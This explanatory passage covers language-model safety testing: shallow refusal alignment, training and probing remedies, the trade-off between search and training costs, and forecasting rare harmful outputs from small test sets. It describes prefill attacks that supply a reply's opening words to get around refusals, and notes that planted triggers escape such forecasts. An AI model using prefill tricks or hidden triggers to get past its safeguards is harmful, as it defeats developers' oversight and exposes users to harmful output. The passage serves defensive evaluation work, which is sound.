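Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99.9 percent of the time, but gives a harmful answer 90 percent of the time when it opens in any other way. Each sample then has a 0.09 percent chance of being harmful. A test with a few hundred samples would probably contain no harmful answers, but a thousand samples have a 59 percent chance of including at least one. Someone who could choose the opening words would get a harmful answer 90 percent of the time.

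The 2024 paper proposed fine-tuning that protects the model's behaviour at these early positions. More recent methods are meant to extend safety through the whole answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with standard preference training on three models, measuring how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. The staged method also made the models more resistant to attacks that supply the opening of the answer.

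Another remedy checks the answer while the model is writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupts an answer with the marker that normally begins the assistant's turn, then examines the model's internal state at that marker. Harmful and harmless answers were much easier to tell apart from this state than from the state at the last ordinary token, and the difference became clearer as the answers grew longer. The model had therefore learned to detect the harm, even where its training didn't reliably stop it from continuing.

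### Comparing the costs

Search costs extra for every query, while most of the cost of training comes at the start. Suppose each answer costs $0.01 and best-of-16 solves a problem. The 15 extra answers add $0.15 per query. If a $200,000 training run lets the model do equally well with one answer, it pays for itself after about 1.33 million queries.

This result excludes the cost of the verifier, which also delays the answer. The table shows how it changes with that cost and other assumptions.

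| Assumption | Saved per query by training | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $0.150 | 1.33 million |
| Verifier costs $0.002 per answer | $0.182 | 1.10 million |
| Trained model's answers cost twice as much | $0.140 | 1.43 million |
| Trained model still needs best-of-4 | $0.120 | 1.67 million |
| Only one query in ten needs search | $0.015 | 13.3 million |

A service with a million queries a day would recover the basic cost in less than a day and a half. With a thousand queries a day, it would take more than three and a half years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. If the system can identify which queries need search, as in the last row, search stays cheaper for much longer.

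If looking up and reading a document adds $0.02 to each query, retrieval costs $200,000 over 10 million queries. But a model trained on today's facts will need retraining when they change. Repeating a $200,000 training run every month would cost $2.4 million a year, while with retrieval someone can correct a single record in the database.

### Rare failures in a billion answers

A fix that looks complete in testing may still leave many failures once the model is in use. If a model fails once in 100,000 answers, a billion answers will contain about 10,000 failures. A test of 10,000 answers would show no failures about 90 percent of the time, and testers would need about 300,000 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

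A detector could catch most of these failures, but at this scale, if it wrongly blocked one in every thousand good answers, it would block about a million good answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from smaller tests. For each query, they measured the probability of a bad answer, even when the model's usual answer was good. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. If $p_{\max}(n)$ is the highest probability expected among $n$ queries, their method assumes that, for large $n$,

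$$-\log\left(-\log p_{\max}(n)\right) \approx a + b \log n$$

They estimated the constants $a$ and $b$ from the ten riskiest queries in a test, then extended the line to a larger number of queries.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces a bad answer once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The formula then predicts a bad answer about once in 460 attempts for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and once in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. A tester who saw only good answers to the first 1,000 queries could still forecast a serious problem.

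Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries' scores did so 72 percent of the time.

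A factor of ten is a wide margin, and a forecast based on ten queries can change considerably with a different test set. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers. It can't forecast the effect of a planted trigger that none of the test queries resemble.

Developers can make test queries more realistic by basing them on actual use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts misaligned behaviour using a simulated deployment based on the company's internal Codex traffic. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of rare failures, so that developers can study them before release. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat the simple baseline of sampling from the model, keeping the outputs that show the unwanted behaviour and fine-tuning a copy of the model on them.
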